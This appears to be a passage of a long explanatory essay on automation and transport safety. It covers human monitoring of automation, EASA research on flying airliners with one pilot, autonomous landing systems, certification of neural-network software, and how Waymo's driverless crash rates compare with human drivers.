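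The evidence that partial automation is worse than ordinary driving is also weak. In 2024, IIHS and its sister institute compared BMW and Nissan cars with and without partial automation. They found little evidence that it prevented crashes, but they also didn't find the rise in crashes we would expect if it were worse than ordinary driving. In Endsley and Kiris's experiment, people who shared decisions with the computer recovered better when it failed than those who left everything to it.

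*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024, *Nature Human Behaviour*) pooled more than 100 experiments that had tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), according to the abstract in The Living Library.

The losses came in tasks that involved making decisions. Combinations of people and AI also lost when the AI alone was better than the people, and gained when the people were better. Bainbridge described a 1980 study that suggests a possible reason. Operators with a computer aid did worse because they made the decisions anyway, and checking the computer added to their work.

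The result is a reason not to assume that a person and a machine together do better than either would alone, but it does not settle the matter for vehicles. The combination was compared with the better of the two, and in a vehicle, which one is better changes from moment to moment. An autopilot holds altitude better than a pilot on a calm night, but the crew of Flight 232 did something that no autopilot of 1989 could do. In most of the experiments, people made a choice after seeing the AI's suggestion, rather than watching a machine for hours and then suddenly taking over. The combinations also did better on average than people working alone, which is the relevant comparison for an airline with no machine that can replace its pilots.

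### Giving people better work

Defenders of pilots reply that the evidence against monitoring comes mostly from motorists, lone operators and volunteers. Airline crews train regularly in simulators and check each other's work, and the pilots in Holbrook's interviews described doing much more than watching. If so, poor monitoring is at least as much a reason to change the pilot's job as to abolish it.

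Some of the experiments support this reply. Casner's pilots did better if they kept thinking about the flight, and Bainbridge cited a simulator study in which pilots planned more during emergencies when the autopilot was on, apparently because it freed them to think. But the volunteers in the 1993 experiment overlooked faults because they had other tasks. Keeping a crew busy probably helps only if the work keeps their attention on what the aircraft is doing.

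Two professional pilots can also fail as a backup, as happened on Flight 447. Both were in the cockpit when the emergency began, but their control sticks did not move together, so one could not easily see that the other was pulling back. Less than six years later, an Indonesia AirAsia crew lost control of an Airbus A320 after the autopilot disconnected. That aircraft also stalled, and 162 people died.

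Both crashes also revealed gaps that training could fill. US and European regulators now require airline pilots to practise recovering from stalls and other losses of control. In 2013 the FAA encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often on normal flights. Bainbridge had proposed that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift, or practise in a simulator where that was impossible. Because nobody can rehearse an unknown fault, she also wanted operators to learn general ways of solving problems instead of fixed responses.

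*The ironies of human factors* (2025), an essay that builds on her paper, criticises safety specialists for treating the variability of human performance as a liability to control, when their procedures and automation would hardly work without people who adapt. The essay presents no measurements, but the Qantas crew's refusal to pump fuel into a leaking wing fits its argument.

Drivers are much harder to help in this way. Nobody sends them to a simulator twice a year, and a carmaker that asked them to steer by hand for ten minutes in every hour would lose customers to one that did not. The main tool is a camera that checks whether the driver is looking at the road, and a system could refuse to continue if the driver isn't. Airlines can require much more of their pilots, but this costs money, and by Bainbridge's reasoning the cost rises as automation improves and pilots have less to do.

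## Can an airliner be as safe with one pilot, or none?

Airlines carry two pilots on short flights and three or four on long ones, so that some can sleep while others fly. Manufacturers have proposed automating part of the pilots' work. A research group led by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre studied two versions of this idea for EASA and published its main reports in June 2025.

In the more modest version, extended minimum-crew operations, two pilots take off and land together, but one flies alone during the cruise while the other rests. In single-pilot operations, the only pilot on board flies the whole trip. *Final Report on Stakeholder Engagement* (Ferraiuolo, 2025) lists Airbus, Dassault and Embraer among the organisations that the researchers consulted, along with associations of pilots, airlines and air traffic controllers.

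### What the automation would have to do

European rules already let one pilot nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes while the other flies. The cruise proposal would extend the time one pilot flies alone to two to two and a half hours, with the autopilot on throughout. The aircraft would have to avoid other traffic by itself, descend if the cabin lost pressure, and detect if the lone pilot fell ill or asleep. It would then wake the other pilot and fly safely until that pilot was ready to take over.

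Some of this equipment is in service. *ATM Consideration*, from the international federation of air traffic controllers (IFATCA), describes a system that Dassault has offered on business jets since 2013. If cabin pressure drops while the jet is above 30,000 feet with the autopilot on, the jet automatically turns 90 degrees left and descends to 15,000 feet. The Airbus A350 has a similar system.

Flying the whole trip with one pilot requires a much more capable aircraft, because that pilot could collapse just after take-off or just before landing. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs*, conclude that the aircraft would then have to complete or abandon a take-off, choose an airport and land, so it "must be capable of autonomous flight". A single-pilot airliner therefore needs most of the technology of a pilotless one. Its pilot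 would mainly monitor the automation, which people do badly, and make decisions in situations nobody had planned for, which demands full alertness.

Roelen and van Droogenbroeck also considered replacing the second pilot with another person. A trained flight attendant or off-duty pilot would have to be on every flight and stay in practice. Someone on the ground could help instead, but one ground operator per flight would save no staff, and an operator watching several flights could be as bored and unprepared as a lone pilot. Either form of ground support would also need a secure radio link.

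### Alone in the simulator

In September 2024, nine crews flew an A350 simulator in Munich. *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes two flights on which the captain left the cockpit to rest and the other pilot, usually a senior first officer, flew alone. On one, a passenger fell ill, lost consciousness, recovered and then had a heart attack. On the other, a hydraulic system failed over the Atlantic, and a second failed once the captain was back in the seat. Under the procedure, the captain could not act or help make decisions for 15 minutes after being called back, to allow for grogginess.

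Four of the nine lone pilots called the captain after the first or second message about the sick passenger. The other five waited until the passenger had a heart attack. Pilots who called early tended to have less work to do alone. But participants said that on a real flight they would hesitate to wake a captain without a good reason, especially if cutting the captain's rest short could force the aircraft to land before its destination.

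In eight of the 18 flights, the lone pilot chose a diversion airport without waiting for the captain, and in four of those the crew later changed the choice. One pilot chose Lisbon, overlooking a notice that the airport had restricted its runway, and realised his mistake while explaining the choice to the captain. Another pilot accidentally switched off the autopilot seconds after the first hydraulic failure and noticed only because a warning sounded.

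The lone pilots rated the mental effort of the hydraulic emergency from 0 to 10. Two gave it 10 and two gave it 0. Several pilots said that the A350's automation made the double failure manageable and that the emergency would have been much harder to handle in an older Airbus.

No crew flew the same emergencies with both pilots present throughout, so the experiment cannot show how many of the mistakes a normal crew would have avoided. The captains also waited in a briefing room or a coffee bar rather than sleeping. Niedermeier and Buch present the results as a way to find hazards, not to measure how often they would occur.

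Pilots did sleep in a smaller experiment in an A320 simulator in Braunschweig. Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025, *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia”*) had crews arrive at 3 a.m. and recorded the resting pilot's brain activity. In three crews, the pilot rested for 67 minutes, until a report came that the destination had closed, and an engine caught fire three minutes later. In two other crews, the pilot rested for the full two and a half hours, and the fire started 40 minutes after the rest ended.

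| Average time from the fire warning | Rest cut short (3 crews) | Full rest (2 crews) |
|---|---|---|
| Press the engine's fire button | 1.0 minutes | 0.9 minutes |
| Release the second extinguisher | 2.0 minutes | 1.8 minutes |
| Clear the warning | 6.1 minutes | 2.3 minutes |

The crews did the urgent steps about equally fast. Most of the gap in the last row comes from one crew that took 11 minutes, and that step was not urgent. However, one of the three pilots woken early judged himself unfit to act, so the captain did both jobs.

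The pilot left flying alone may be the greater worry. Four of the five reported high fatigue, and several thought they had briefly fallen asleep. One said he would soon have ended the rest period himself. But they had slept for only about three and a half hours before the test and were not allowed coffee or food, their usual ways of staying awake. The researchers had planned for ten crews to fly both versions but found only five, each of which flew once. With so few crews, the experiment could have missed even a large effect of sleepiness.

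### Why the researchers could not show equal safety

Zon and Roelen's *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (2025) combined these results with a survey of pilots and earlier research, and compared one pilot with two in 25 situations, from a routine handover to a fire. According to EASA's summary, equivalent safety for the cruise proposal ["cannot be sufficiently demonstrated"] with current cockpits. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck likewise found that single-pilot flights could not match today's safety until several major problems were solved.

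Incapacitation is the clearest problem. American accident data for 1980 to 1989 include 51 cases in which a pilot on a scheduled airline flight became incapacitated, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft every time. On charter and other on-demand commercial flights there were 32 cases and 32 deaths, all on flights with one pilot.

Partial impairment is more common than sudden collapse, which is rare. More than 4,000 pilots answered the survey's questions about impairment, and on average they reported noticing a subtly impaired colleague about twice in every 1,000 flight hours. That figure includes severe tiredness, and pilots with something to report may have been more likely to answer. Zon and Roelen found no instrument that detects impairment as well as a colleague, who can notice odd behaviour and ask a question. In an older simulator study, colleagues took 90 seconds on average to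 notice a subtle incapacitation, which is probably quick enough in the cruise but not just after take-off.

A flight attendant could check on a lone pilot every 15 minutes, but might arrive too late or miss subtle signs, and many cargo flights have no cabin crew. A system that requires the pilot to press a button at intervals, like those on some trains, would detect sleep better than confusion.

Removing the second pilot also removes a check on the other pilot's mistakes. Software can check predictable steps, for example by detecting that the pilot is about to shut down the wrong engine. Zon and Roelen found nothing that could replace the second pilot in checking judgements, such as which airport to divert to. A pilot who checks his own decision may repeat the same error.

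The resting pilot cannot help at once. Earlier research found that grogginess after waking can last up to 35 minutes, and people judge their own recovery badly. But pilots may not keep to a waiting period in a real emergency, since six of the nine A350 captains broke the 15-minute rule during the hydraulic failure. If the cabin suddenly lost pressure at 35,000 feet, the sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand what was happening and put on a mask within the 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness a person has at that altitude.

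A lone pilot also has more work to do when something fails. In the A350 simulator, the pilots had to enter the hydraulic failure by hand into the software that calculates landing distance. Three crews left reverse thrust out of the calculation, perhaps on purpose. The result ruled out every nearby runway, so they chose London, about an hour further away. Transferring the failure data automatically would reduce the work. A more basic problem is that the lone pilot cannot leave to use the toilet. Healthy pilots go about every two hours on average, and a rest period can last two and a half hours.

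These findings do not show that one pilot in the cruise would be less safe than two. Zon and Roelen tested the idea mainly with existing cockpits, which nobody had proposed to use unchanged. They repeatedly note that the manufacturers had not given them enough detail to assess the planned equipment.

### What EASA did next

EASA has set aside single-pilot operations for now. AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025) reported that the agency wanted further research and new technology before recommending them. EASA redirected its rule-making towards better equipment for two-pilot crews, describing a "Smart Cockpit" that would reduce workload, monitor the pilots' alertness and guard against security threats. Airlines would have to use the equipment with two pilots, and data from those flights would have to show a safety benefit, before EASA considered new ways of flying.

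In 2022, more than 40 countries asked ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, to help prepare for airliners with fewer pilots. Since the study, European pilots' unions have asked ICAO to take its findings into account. Airbus tested camera-based automatic take-offs in 2020, but according to Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, such functions were still at the research stage for cockpits with two pilots.

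### Alone by design

The study's security scenario covers bombs, hijackers and unruly passengers, but the study leaves out a pilot who intends to crash. Most airline pilots known to have deliberately crashed did so after a colleague had left the cockpit, and the cruise proposal would schedule such an absence on every long flight.

If a pilot is now alone for ten minutes of a flight while a colleague uses the toilet, a 150-minute rest period would make that time 15 times as long. The risk would not necessarily rise by the same factor, because the Germanwings co-pilot needed only about ten minutes to crash the aircraft. But a suicidal pilot would no longer have to wait for a chance to be alone, and a sleeping colleague would take longer to notice a descent than one standing outside the door. With only two pilots on board, no other pilot could take the resting pilot's place.

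In the A320 experiment the resting pilot slept in the cockpit, where he could intervene once awake. In the A350 experiment he rested outside the cockpit. Some pilots in Braunschweig said that sleep in the cockpit seat was less restful than in a proper crew rest area, but resting outside the cockpit puts a locked door between the two pilots.

Equipment that detects closed eyes or missed responses would not stop a pilot who was awake and deliberately crashing the aircraft, as the Germanwings co-pilot was. To prevent that, the aircraft would need to check whether its flight path was safe instead of whether the pilot was alert.

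Removing every pilot would eliminate deliberate crashes by pilots (d), but leaving one pilot alone during the cruise could make them more likely than they are with two. Nobody has measured how much the extra time alone would matter.

### Machines that already act without the pilot

In 2014, the US Air Force began fitting its F-16 fighters with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system. It continually compares the jet's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If the jet is about to crash and the pilot hasn't reacted, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up hard and returns control to the pilot. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots, including some who had passed out in tight turns.

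The designers' first priority was that the system should do no harm, their second was that it should not get in the pilot's way, and their third was preventing a crash. They therefore made it act only at the last moment, so pilots rarely have a reason to turn it off. An airliner cannot pull up nearly as sharply, so a similar system would have to act earlier and would probably cause more false alarms. It would also have to avoid intervening during normal landings.

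Some small aircraft can land by themselves in an emergency. Garmin's Autoland, which American regulators first approved in 2020, starts when a passenger presses a button or when the aircraft detects that the pilot isn't responding. It picks an airport based on distance, runway length, weather, terrain and fuel. It then announces the emergency over the radio, flies the approach using satellite navigation, measures the aircraft's height with a radio altimeter, lands, brakes and stops the engines.

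The system was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air flying from Aspen landed itself near Denver. The automatic radio messages announced that the pilot was incapacitated, and early news reports repeated this. The operator later said that the two pilots had put on oxygen masks after the cabin lost pressure. It said the system had engaged by itself, and the pilots had let it continue because of icing, mountains and uncertainty about the fault. The landing shows that the system can complete a real flight, but it does not show that the pilots would have been unable to land the aircraft themselves. The system also did not have to handle an engine failure or damaged controls.

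Cargo companies can try flying with nobody on board sooner than airlines can, because a crash would endanger only people on the ground and in other aircraft. In late 2023, the American company Reliable Robotics flew a Cessna Caravan, a small single-engine cargo plane, with nobody inside while a pilot about 50 miles away supervised. A company with a few such aircraft could give each flight its own supervisor, so nobody would have to watch several flights at once, but this would save little on pilots' pay.

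Military drones have a longer record. In 2014 The Washington Post published Air Force figures for the most serious class of accident, which included any that destroyed the aircraft or caused at least $2 million in damage.

| Aircraft | Serious accidents per 100,000 flight hours, roughly 2009–2013 |
|---|---|
| MQ-1 Predator (drone) | 4.8 |
| MQ-9 Reaper (drone) | 3.2 |
| F-16 (fighter with a pilot on board) | 2.0 |
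| F-15 (fighter with a pilot on board) | 1.5 |

The Predator's rate had been about 14 in its earlier years, so experience and improvements helped a great deal. These drones still compare badly with fighters, even though fighters fly more dangerous manoeuvres. Part of the reason is that the Air Force, with no life on board to protect, accepted cheap aircraft with one engine and few backup systems. Operators also had a narrow camera view, couldn't feel vibration or hear an engine failing, and sometimes lost the radio link.

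The accident record of these drones is weak evidence about a pilotless airliner, which would have an ordinary airliner's backup systems and fly between well-equipped airports. The drones also had human pilots on the ground, so many of the accidents still involved human error. The record is better evidence about moving a pilot to the ground than about replacing one with software.

### One failure in a billion hours

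Regulators already have a standard for equipment that must not fail. The more harm a failure would do, the rarer it has to be.

| Effect of the failure | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Major, such as a significant increase in the crew's workload | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous, such as serious injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic, normally the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

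The one-in-a-billion figure comes from a rough calculation. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the risk equally among them, which gives each a one-in-a-billion chance per flight hour. They also require that no single fault can cause such a failure.

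Many aircraft systems meet safety requirements partly because pilots can respond when they fail. A failure that a crew can handle counts as major, but the same failure might destroy an aircraft with no crew, and the allowed probability of that failure would then be 10,000 times lower. Boeing rated unwanted MCAS movements on the 737 MAX as less than catastrophic because it expected pilots to correct them.

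If 36.5 million flights a year last two hours each, airliners fly 73 million hours a year. A function that just meets the target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours would then fail about once every 14 years. One extra crash every 20 months would cancel the estimated safety gain from removing airline pilots, and about eight new functions at that failure rate would cause that many. Real systems often have lower failure rates than the target allows, but a pilotless aircraft might need far more than eight new functions.

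The same arithmetic applies if a lone pilot collapses. Zon and Roelen put the chance of sudden, complete incapacitation in airline pilots aged 55 to 65 at about one in a million, presumably per flight hour. To limit the resulting crashes to one in a billion, the automation would have to land safely in 999 of every 1,000 such emergencies. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck cite a rate of medical incapacitation about 20 times lower, at which the automation could fail in about one of every 45 emergencies and still meet that target. The one-in-a-billion standard is for equipment failures and does not formally apply to pilots, but the comparison shows how reliable a backup would have to be.

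A system that met the one-in-a-billion limit could still crash by doing exactly what its designers specified in a situation they had not foreseen. The limit covers failures, but s, the harm from rescues that the machine would not make, arises largely from rare cases in which the software has not failed.

Software has no parts that wear out, so regulators do not ask for its failure rate. For the most critical programs, developers write down every requirement, trace each piece of code to a requirement, and run tests that exercise every decision in the code. This method does not fit learned software, such as a neural network that finds a runway in a camera image. Its behaviour comes from millions of numbers adjusted during training, and engineers cannot trace a particular number to a requirement. The network does much the same calculation on every image, so a few tests can run all its code but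 reveal almost nothing about which images it will misread.

Designers also cannot simply add a second network, because networks trained on similar pictures tend to make the same mistakes, which is a common fault. If each network misread one runway in 100,000 and their errors were independent, both would be wrong once in ten billion landings. With common faults, the true figure could be much closer to one in 100,000. Test flying cannot feasibly confirm a rate as low as one in a billion.

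In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford proved mathematically that small neural networks designed to help drones avoid collisions would obey certain rules for every input in a given range. Those networks had five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft. Such proofs are harder for a network that processes camera images, because an image has millions of inputs and nobody has a precise mathematical definition of what a runway looks like. Engineers can instead let a learned program make suggestions while a simple conventional program rejects any that break fixed limits. The conventional program can catch a command to fly into a mountain by checking it against a map, but this approach works less well for choosing between landing in a river and trying to reach a distant runway.

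### The unions and the manufacturers

Pilots' unions read the European study as support for keeping two pilots. In Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*, Tanja Harter, president of the European Cockpit Association, says the study's conclusion "confirms our long-standing concerns". The association considers the idea stalled for now, according to the British aviation magazine FLYER. The unions argue that a second pilot notices if the other falls ill, catches errors and shares the work in an emergency. Pilots in the Braunschweig experiment added that junior pilots learn from senior ones in the cockpit, so flying alone would weaken the next generation's training.

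The study supports the unions on each of these functions, but a finding that safety had not been demonstrated is weaker than a finding of danger. Some of its evidence also favors the manufacturers. Pilots mentioned fatigue more often than any other impairment in the survey, and many said that they or a colleague had fallen asleep. A planned rest with an alertness monitor could be safer than two tired pilots with no monitor.

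Manufacturers also argue that modern cockpits already do much of the second pilot's work. Airbus's aims for the cruise proposal include managing drowsiness, simplifying the controls, giving more help with failures and making the aircraft more resilient. If Airbus achieved these aims, the crash record of small aircraft flown by one pilot would be a poor guide to the proposal's safety, because few of those aircraft had comparable equipment. But Airbus had not explained to the researchers how it would achieve these aims.

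Airlines could save money by carrying fewer pilots on long flights. Zon and Roelen expected little economic benefit unless regulators also let crews work longer hours, and they found no sign of such a change. Pilots in the Munich experiment feared that airlines would use the rest periods to extend flights. If a pilot's rest were cut short on such a flight, the crew might be unable to reach its destination legally, which would give the lone pilot another reason not to wake a colleague.

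EASA's decision to prove the new equipment with two pilots will also make it harder for manufacturers to show that one pilot is as safe as two. Alertness monitors, better failure displays and automatic diversion should make two-pilot crews safer too, so one pilot with the equipment would have to match two pilots who also have it.

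## Do driverless cars crash less than human drivers?

Crash data exist for driverless taxis but not for pilotless airliners. Waymo's taxis drove 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026: 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. As of late November, these were the latest results Waymo had published.

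| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |

The interval is the range of plausible reductions given chance variation. It is calculated from Waymo's crash counts using a standard method and treats the human benchmark as exact, so the real uncertainty is larger. The serious-injury figure has the widest interval because it is based on about three crashes, where human drivers would have had 58.

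The reductions have hardly changed as the fleet has grown. After about 170 million miles, Waymo reported 92% fewer serious-injury crashes, 82% fewer injury crashes and 83% fewer airbag crashes. At 220 million miles, in March 2026, the figures were 94%, 82% and 82% (Waymo, 2026).

There is no sign that Waymo's running total in Phoenix hides a recent decline in safety. *Data*, a news article about the company's record there, gives 0.58 injury crashes per million miles over the 68.6 million miles up to December 2025. By June 2026 the rate over 92.1 million miles was 0.56, so the rate for the miles driven in between must have been about 0.5.

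### How the comparison works

The data on Waymo crashes come from reports to NHTSA, which since 2021 has required companies that run automated vehicles to report crashes, including many that a private motorist would not report. In 41% of the Waymo collisions with other vehicles or objects, no vehicle's speed changed by as much as one mile an hour.

Waymo counts a crash as an injury crash if anyone was hurt, inside or outside its car, whoever was at fault. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car. If a Waymo car braked suddenly and two cars behind it collided with each other, the crash would not count. Police records also leave out human drivers whose cars were not touched, so the rule treats both sides alike, but the comparison excludes crashes that a car causes without being hit or hitting anything.

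The human benchmark uses police crash reports and state estimates of miles driven, for passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. It counts each vehicle in a crash separately, because most crashes involve two or more vehicles and a fleet's record includes every crash that one of its cars is in. In 2022, American police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a fleet with the lower number would make it look about 1.7 times as dangerous, relative to human drivers, as it is.

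Many people also never report their crashes. NHTSA estimates that police do not hear about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo scales up the police figures to allow for the missing ones. The injury rate works out as follows:

- Waymo's cars had about 183 injury crashes in 271.3 million miles, or 0.67 per million.
- The benchmark of 3.77 implies that police recorded about 2.56 per million, since 2.56 / 0.68 = 3.77.
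- The reduction is 1 − 0.67 / 3.77 = 82%.
- Without the correction it would be 1 − 0.67 / 2.56 = 74%.

The correction therefore adds eight percentage points to this result. It is a national estimate, and reporting habits may differ between cities. Waymo does not apply it to airbag or serious-injury crashes, because nobody has estimated how many airbag crashes go unreported. As a result, the human rates for those crashes are probably slightly too low, which makes Waymo look worse by comparison.

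The last step adjusts the human crash rate for where the driverless cars drive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people have eight crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs. If they do a fifth of their driving downtown and the rest in the suburbs, their average is 3.2. The benchmark for a taxi fleet that did 70% of its driving downtown would be 6.2, the rate at which people would crash if they split their miles the same way. Waymo does this calculation for small areas within each county.

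Researchers cannot match driverless and human driving by time of day because the mileage figures are annual averages. In a study for IIHS, Teoh and colleagues found that 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. Without mileage by hour, they could not tell whether the cars drive more at night or drive less well in the dark.

### Large gains at junctions, smaller ones from behind

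Waymo's cars avoid some kinds of crash much better than others. The table gives injury crashes over the 271.3 million miles, with intervals calculated as above.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |
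| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% | 90% to over 99% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | 82% | 69–91% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Following an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | 59% | 37–73% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

Almost half of the injury crashes that Waymo's cars avoided would have happened at junctions, and almost half of those they still had were front-to-rear collisions. In most of these collisions, someone else probably drove into the Waymo car. Among the two-vehicle crashes in Teoh's smaller sample, Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead twice, while other drivers ran into them 13 times. Waymo's cars were hit from behind at a rate 40% below that of human-driven cars, but the interval runs from 65% below to 3% above, so there may be no difference.

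An automated car can do little about an inattentive driver behind it, but it could make rear-end crashes more likely by braking for no obvious reason, as some critics suspect. If it does, automated cars should be hit from behind more often per mile than human-driven cars. Teoh's figures show a lower rate, although 13 crashes are too few to rule out a small increase.

An earlier, peer-reviewed study by Kusano and five colleagues found the same pattern at junctions. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covered 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. It found 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions (interval 87–99%) and 91% fewer with an airbag deployed (76–98%). Waymo's rate was not significantly higher than the human rate in any of 11 types of crash. Waymo now applies the study's method to five times as many miles on its website.

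*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) avoids mileage by comparing the mix of crashes in federal reports on every company's automated cars, 828 incidents from 2021 to 2024, with the mix in a national sample of police-reported crashes. The share of automated cars' crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 23% to 46% of the share for human drivers, depending on how serious a crash had to be to count. For single-vehicle crashes, it was 19% to 56% of the human share.

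The mix of crashes does not show how often the cars crash. A fleet that crashed ten times as often as human drivers could still have a small proportion of single-vehicle crashes. But if the total rate is lower than that of human drivers, as it is for Waymo, a smaller share means that the cars avoid single-vehicle crashes especially well. Jang's result therefore supports Waymo's table without using Waymo's mileage or benchmark.

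Jang used a language model to sort written crash reports by type. The model's labels matched the coded fields in the federal data 74% of the time, and no coded field identifies turns across another vehicle's path. When he used only the coded vehicle movements to set an upper limit on such crashes, some versions of the test could not rule out a normal or higher share. The single-vehicle result is more reliable because the model tended to overcount those crashes, which made the difference look smaller than it was.

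The sorting also exposed a weakness in the reports, which the operating companies write. The coded data on where the vehicles touched showed 26 crashes in which the automated car had hit another vehicle, but the model identified only seven from the companies' descriptions. Jang used the contact data to estimate which car did the hitting. For every rear-end crash in which another vehicle hit an automated car, there were only 0.12 in which an automated car hit another vehicle (interval 0.05–0.23). For human drivers the ratio is one, since every such crash has one car in front and one behind. Teoh's team used the companies' descriptions to make the same judgement, so it may have undercounted the crashes in which the Waymo car did the hitting.

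### What outsiders have found

Waymo or people working with it have produced most of the evidence so far, and Quartz reports that critics therefore want more independent evaluations. In Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that dashboards of totals can serve as publicity that plays down rare cases, traffic jams and minor incidents.

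The IIHS study is the most useful independent check because it handled the hardest step differently, reducing the Waymo figures instead of scaling up the human ones. Three researchers read the reports from all companies, removed duplicates and incidents such as scraping the underside of the car on a car-park ramp, and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. At least two of the three had to agree on each answer. Only 22% of 736 crashes met this test, including those marked "maybe".

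Sixty-four of these reports involved a driverless Waymo. Over about 50 million miles, that is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68% (interval 60–75%). The reduction in injury crashes was 81%, nearly the same as Waymo's own figure. Injury severity was missing from seven of the 64 reports. If all seven involved injuries, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 72%.

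Waymo's method relies on an estimate of how many crashes people leave unreported, while IIHS's relies on personal judgement about brief, partly redacted descriptions. Both use mileage figures and crash reports from Waymo. Company reports can be incomplete. For example, NHTSA penalised Cruise, a rival then owned by General Motors, for failing to fully report a 2023 crash in which one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Hiding a serious-injury crash altogether would be harder, because other people and the police would usually know about it.

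In San Francisco, the size of Waymo's advantage depends on the benchmark. Waymo's cars have had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles there. That is 90% below the human rate Waymo uses, 6.71, which it has weighted towards the streets where its taxis drive most. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, where human drivers had 1.27 police-reported injury crashes per million miles, or about 1.87 with the 32% correction. Waymo's rate is 64% below the corrected figure.

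Waymo's figure is probably closer to the truth, because human drivers crash more in dense traffic, where its taxis operate. But the benchmark is 3.6 times the regional rate, and 64% is the better figure for a reader who doubts the weighting. For all police-reportable crashes, IIHS found Waymo's rate only 35% below that of human drivers in San Francisco. That estimate is based on 25 crashes, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 4% to 58%.

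Insurance claims provide a check that does not rely on police reports. Waymo and Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, counted liability claims, which people make when they say the insured vehicle harmed them or their property. A crash in which somebody hits a car from behind would not normally lead to a claim against the car that was hit. According to the summary in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026), the study found nine claims for property damage and two for injuries in 25.3 million driverless miles, which were 88% and 92% below the rates for human drivers in the same areas. An earlier study of 3.8 million miles found 76% fewer claims for property damage and no injury claims.

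Swiss Re is a useful partner because it has a commercial interest in pricing this risk correctly, but Waymo's staff co-wrote the study. There were also only two injury claims, compared with the roughly 25 that human drivers would have had. With so few claims, the true reduction could be as small as about 71%.

### Sober drivers and new cars

The human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so Teoh and colleagues say it shows how people drive on average, not how well a person could drive. The average is the right measure for a city deciding whether to allow driverless taxis, but someone choosing between a driverless taxi and a careful human driver needs a benchmark of careful drivers.

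Nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because no one records how many miles people drive in that state. To match Waymo's 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, these drivers would need to avoid 82% of the injury crashes that the average driver has. They might avoid most single-vehicle crashes, but they would find it harder to avoid crashes caused by other people's mistakes at junctions or by drivers who hit them from behind. If their injury crash rate were half the average, Waymo's would still be about 64% lower than theirs.

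Waymo has used simulations to compare its software with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the danger. The simulations test how well the software avoids a particular collision, and they do not measure its crash rate on real roads.

Another objection is that Waymo's cars are new, well maintained and full of expensive sensors, while the average American car is old. Infobae cites critics who say the comparison mainly shows that automatic emergency braking works, but such braking cannot explain most of the gain. By Waymo's account, it prevents about half of rear-end crashes, which are about a quarter of all crashes, so it would remove roughly 12% of the total.

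The Swiss Re study (Waymo, 2024) also compared Waymo's cars with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, many of which had emergency braking, lane keeping and blind-spot warnings. Waymo's cars had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims. The newer human-driven cars did only slightly better than the average human-driven car. They still had ordinary drivers, so the study does not show how safe the best available car would be with a careful driver.

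### Freeways, empty seats and deaths

Waymo's results exclude freeways because it has driven too few miles on them to compare, and in May 2026 it paused its freeway service to fix how its cars handle construction sites. None of the cities where it operates gets much snow. Even on surface streets, the comparison is imperfect. In the IIHS data, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Without data on miles driven at each speed limit, researchers cannot tell how much of the gap between Waymo and human drivers comes from slower roads, where human drivers' crashes are also less severe.

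A driverless car can also travel with nobody inside, so there are fewer people to hurt. Waymo's cars drove nearly half of their California miles in the third quarter of 2026 without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Jang studied driverless crashes that caused an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment. Someone was hurt in 44% of these crashes when the car had passengers and in 14% when it was empty. Among comparable human crashes, the share was 66%. He estimates that empty cars explain about 42% of the difference in severity between driverless and human crashes.

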